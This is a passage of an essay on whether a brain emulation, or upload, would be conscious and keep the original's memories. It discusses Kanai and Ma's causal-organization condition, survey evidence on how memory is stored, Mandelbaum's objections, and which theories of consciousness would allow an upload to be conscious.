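Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation also pairs states one to one. Kanai and Ma add interventions on internal parts and require that the states be the system's own. They work out the mathematics only for deterministic systems with finitely many states that change in discrete steps. The system's current group of states, together with the intervention and input, must determine the next group. Molecular noise probably prevents this in a real brain, so a usable version would have to match probabilities instead.

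### Three machines with the same outputs

Their example is the small system from the unfolding argument, with two on-or-off variables, an input *u* and the output *x*:

new x = y,  new y = x ⊕ u

Suppose *x* and *y* start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. After the first step *y* is 1, so *x* becomes 1 at time 2. An experimenter can change this by acting on *y*:

| Intervention | Outputs at times 0 to 4 |
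|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Set y to 0 once, at time 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Hold y at 0 from time 1 onwards | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A *recurrent machine* stores *x* and *y* in two registers and overwrites them at every step. It reproduces all three rows, and the experimenter has to act on only one register.

In the *unfolded circuit*, the experimenter can produce the second row by changing one component, but to produce the third row she must hold three components at 0, one for each moment.

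A *table* lists the outputs for each of the eight possible sequences of three inputs. Nothing in it corresponds to *y*, so she cannot make either intervention. Altering an entry changes the output for only one sequence of inputs.

A recording fails even without an intervention. If the first input were 0 instead of 1, the real system would give 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, but the recording would still play 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

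Kanai and Ma's earlier theory, Canonical Functionalism, counted the recurrent machine, the unfolded circuit and the table as equivalent because it compared only their outputs for every possible input. The new condition separates them. But needing to hold three components instead of one does not seem enough to remove an experience. Treating the unfolded circuit as unconscious requires explaining why a single lasting component matters, which Kanai and Ma leave to theories of consciousness.

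They use the recurrent machine to answer Maudlin. In that machine, the register that produces the present state is also the one that would respond differently if someone changed it. Olympia's backup copies do nothing on the actual run, so they do not count as part of its organization, and connecting or disconnecting them cannot switch an experience on or off. This also makes Maudlin's first claim too permissive, because a machine can run the right program without having the right active parts.

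The line between active and idle parts is less clear in a brain. Removing a neuron that stays silent for a minute would leave every other neuron's spikes unchanged during that minute, much as removing a copy of Klara leaves the tanks unchanged. But a silent neuron still responds to its inputs below the firing threshold, and it is not obvious whether that response is enough to make it "load-bearing", as the condition requires.

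### What the preservation result assumes

Let *Q* be some feature of a person's mental life, such as having a headache, and let *K* be a system's causal organization at the chosen level of detail. Kanai and Ma assume that *Q* depends only on *K*. If *M* meets their condition, then *K* is the same for *M* and *B*, and therefore

Q(M) = Q(B)

The proof takes only a few lines and, as the paper acknowledges, has no hidden steps. It assumes that consciousness depends on causal organization, which Searle, Lerchner and Seth deny, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. It also does not show that any existing computer meets the condition. But it makes the disagreement more precise, because a critic who accepts the assumption has to name the part of the organization that the upload lacks.

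No upload would match a brain exactly, so there is also an approximate version. If the two organizations differ by less than *ε*, the experiences differ by less than *Lε*:

d(Q(B), Q(M)) < L ε

*L* measures how sensitive experience is to changes in organization. For example, if *L* were 2 and the organizations differed by less than 0.01, the experiences would differ by less than 0.02. Nobody yet knows how to measure either difference.

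The result also assumes that a single *L* works for all the systems concerned, which may be false because brains sometimes change abruptly. A little more anaesthetic can make a patient lose consciousness, and a small error in a model might have a large effect near such a point. Even a large difference would not imply that the upload has no experience, since it might be conscious in a way that has little to do with the original person.

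### Whether brain structure holds a person's memories

Kanai and Ma leave open which level of detail matters for consciousness. There is more evidence about memory. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the blood flow until the brain's electrical activity ceases, and the patient's long-term memories survive. So these memories must depend on something that lasts without electrical activity.

Most neuroscientists think a simulation would mainly have to preserve the synapses. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing long-term memories, but that the evidence is still not conclusive. However, the small spines on which many synapses sit disappear from some neurons in the cold and come back in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something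 besides the synapses may help to record where they belong.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details.

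Fewer were confident that anyone could read a memory from structure alone. Of the respondents, 45.6% agreed that at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, could in principle be extracted from a static snapshot that included every biomolecule, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 5.2% chose quantum properties.

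The survey then asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a method that fixes a brain chemically before cooling it for storage. Participants had to assume that the method had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal.

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could someone decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
| Could someone build an emulation with the original's memories, using activity recordings only from other animals of the species? | 40% |
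| Could someone build one if they also had recordings from the same animal? | 62% |

The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few participants were close to the 41% figure. The median answer was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants gave a human emulation an even chance of existing by about 2125.

Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts were less likely to select themselves. One of the institutions behind the survey is the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people for possible revival. The survey defined an emulation by its internal causal structure and behaviour, so the answers are not evidence of whether an emulation would feel anything.

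The rise from 40% to 62% fits Zanichelli and colleagues' point that structure alone leaves many of a brain's parameters undetermined. Learning can change how easily a neuron fires, so an upload that used typical values for each type of cell might think like a person in general but lack some of the original's memories and habits. Because of this uncertainty, the biostasis specialists quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mostly recommend preserving as much molecular structure as possible.

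### Mandelbaum's case against copying the wiring

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that a copy of someone's wiring would reproduce their mind. A connectome, the map of that wiring, leaves out neuromodulators and hormones. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections. An upload with someone's exact wiring might therefore be a "sickly sloth" even though the original was full of energy.

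This is a good argument against uploads that copy only the wiring. Mandelbaum thinks it leaves functionalists with an unattractive choice. They can become what he calls *subneural functionalists* and hold that the relevant organization lies below the level of whole neurons, perhaps far below. Uploading would then require so much more information that it may never be practical. Or they can give up functionalism about consciousness and accept a biological theory.

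The first option may be less damaging than he suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom already expected that an upload would have to model neuromodulators. A model can be much more detailed than a wiring diagram without copying the brain molecule for molecule, and the examples of hormones and drugs don't show that it would need that much detail.

Mandelbaum also compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. According to *higher-order thought theory*, a state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. According to *global workspace theory*, it is conscious when its content is available to many other processes at once, such as reasoning, speech and movement. Both define consciousness by what a state does, so both are compatible with a conscious upload. According to the *biological theory*, which he associates with Ned Block, consciousness depends on the particular electrical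 and chemical machinery of neurons.

Block argues that consciousness cannot simply be availability for report. He cites an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then tells them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from any row. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that they consciously see all the letters but can report only some.

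Even if he is right, this does not count against an accurate upload being conscious. Its simulated visual system would hold the same twelve letters for the same short time, and the upload would give the same reports. The experiment is evidence against theories that identify consciousness with wide availability, but it does not show that the earlier visual processing must happen in living cells.

Mandelbaum goes on to argue that an upload without feelings might not do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a system without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it might have no beliefs either. It would then be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to motivate. But if an upload did nothing, the model would have left something out. If the model is faithful, its simulated motor neurons will fire when the original's would have, and the upload will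 get up and make breakfast, whether or not we call the cause a desire.

### Body, learning and time

Mandelbaum does not think the need for a body is a serious obstacle, since anyone able to copy a brain could also supply it with senses, limbs and objects to handle. Almost any workable body might be enough for the upload to have some experiences, but to have the original's experiences it would need a body much more like the original's. A pianist's brain has adapted to the reach of her hands, and her moods depend partly on signals from her heart and hormones. Kanai and Ma can include all of this in the organization that the machine has to match. A simulated body would then be enough if what matters is its role in that organization, which biological naturalists dispute.

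The upload also has to keep learning as the original would have. People differ in how quickly they learn and forget, so a model with the right synapses but the wrong learning rules might start out like the original and gradually develop different habits.

Even a perfect model would soon have different experiences from the original, because neural noise would affect each differently. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, compares this to copying a slot machine. A good copy should be as unpredictable as the original, so it should not produce the same sequence of results. He argues that brain noise is "wild", with rare extreme events whose effects return at irregular intervals, and that an attempt to copy someone might therefore create an entirely different person.

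Programs can also generate this kind of noise. A simulation that diverges from the original could still have started with the same mental life, since chance events in the original's own brain could also have made her life go differently.

An upload that runs slowly would have trouble dealing with the outside world, but the slowness may not change what it experiences. If its surroundings are simulated at the same slow rate, its states follow one another as they would at full speed, and it cannot notice the difference. Kanai and Ma's condition is then met unless the real duration of brain events is part of the organization that matters. They say that a theory on which consciousness needs continuity in time would have to include duration.

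Pauses raise a similar problem. Suppose an operator stops the program overnight while the upload has a toothache, and after the restart it reports a pain that lasted ten seconds. A functionalist can accept the report as correct, because none of the upload's states changed during the night. Patients whose brain activity stops during surgery also wake up with their memories and character, so a long gap need not destroy a mental life. But this does not show that a single experience could continue across thousands of tiny gaps, as it might have to on a computer that updates a few neurons at a time.

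### Requirements by theory

The table lists what an upload would need under each theory. The third column is partly inference, because most of these theorists were trying to explain consciousness in general rather than what makes one person's experience differ from another's.

| Theory | To be conscious at all | To have the original's experiences | Accurate upload on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
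| Higher-order thought theory | Thoughts about its own mental states | The same states and the same thoughts about them | Could qualify |
| Global workspace theory | Information available to many processes at once | The same information, available in the same circumstances | Could qualify |
| Kanai and Ma's computational view | The right causal organization, which they do not specify | The original's organization at the right level of detail | Qualifies if it meets their condition |
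| Subneural functionalism | The right organization below the level of neurons | The original's modulators, ion channels and perhaps molecules | Could qualify with a detailed enough model |
| Embodied views | A body and surroundings | A body and surroundings like the original's | Could qualify with a robot body, or a simulated one if that counts |
| Integrated information theory | Hardware with enough integrated cause–effect power | Hardware with the same cause–effect structure as the original brain | No humanlike experience |
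| Electromagnetic field theories | A suitable physical field | A field with the same pattern as the original's | Fails |
| Penrose–Hameroff proposal | An uncomputable quantum process | The same kind of process, organized as in the original brain | Fails |
| Block's biological theory | The electrical and chemical machinery of neurons, or something close to it | That machinery, arranged as in the original brain | Fails |
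| Seth's biological naturalism | Being alive in the relevant sense | A living brain and body like the original's | Fails |
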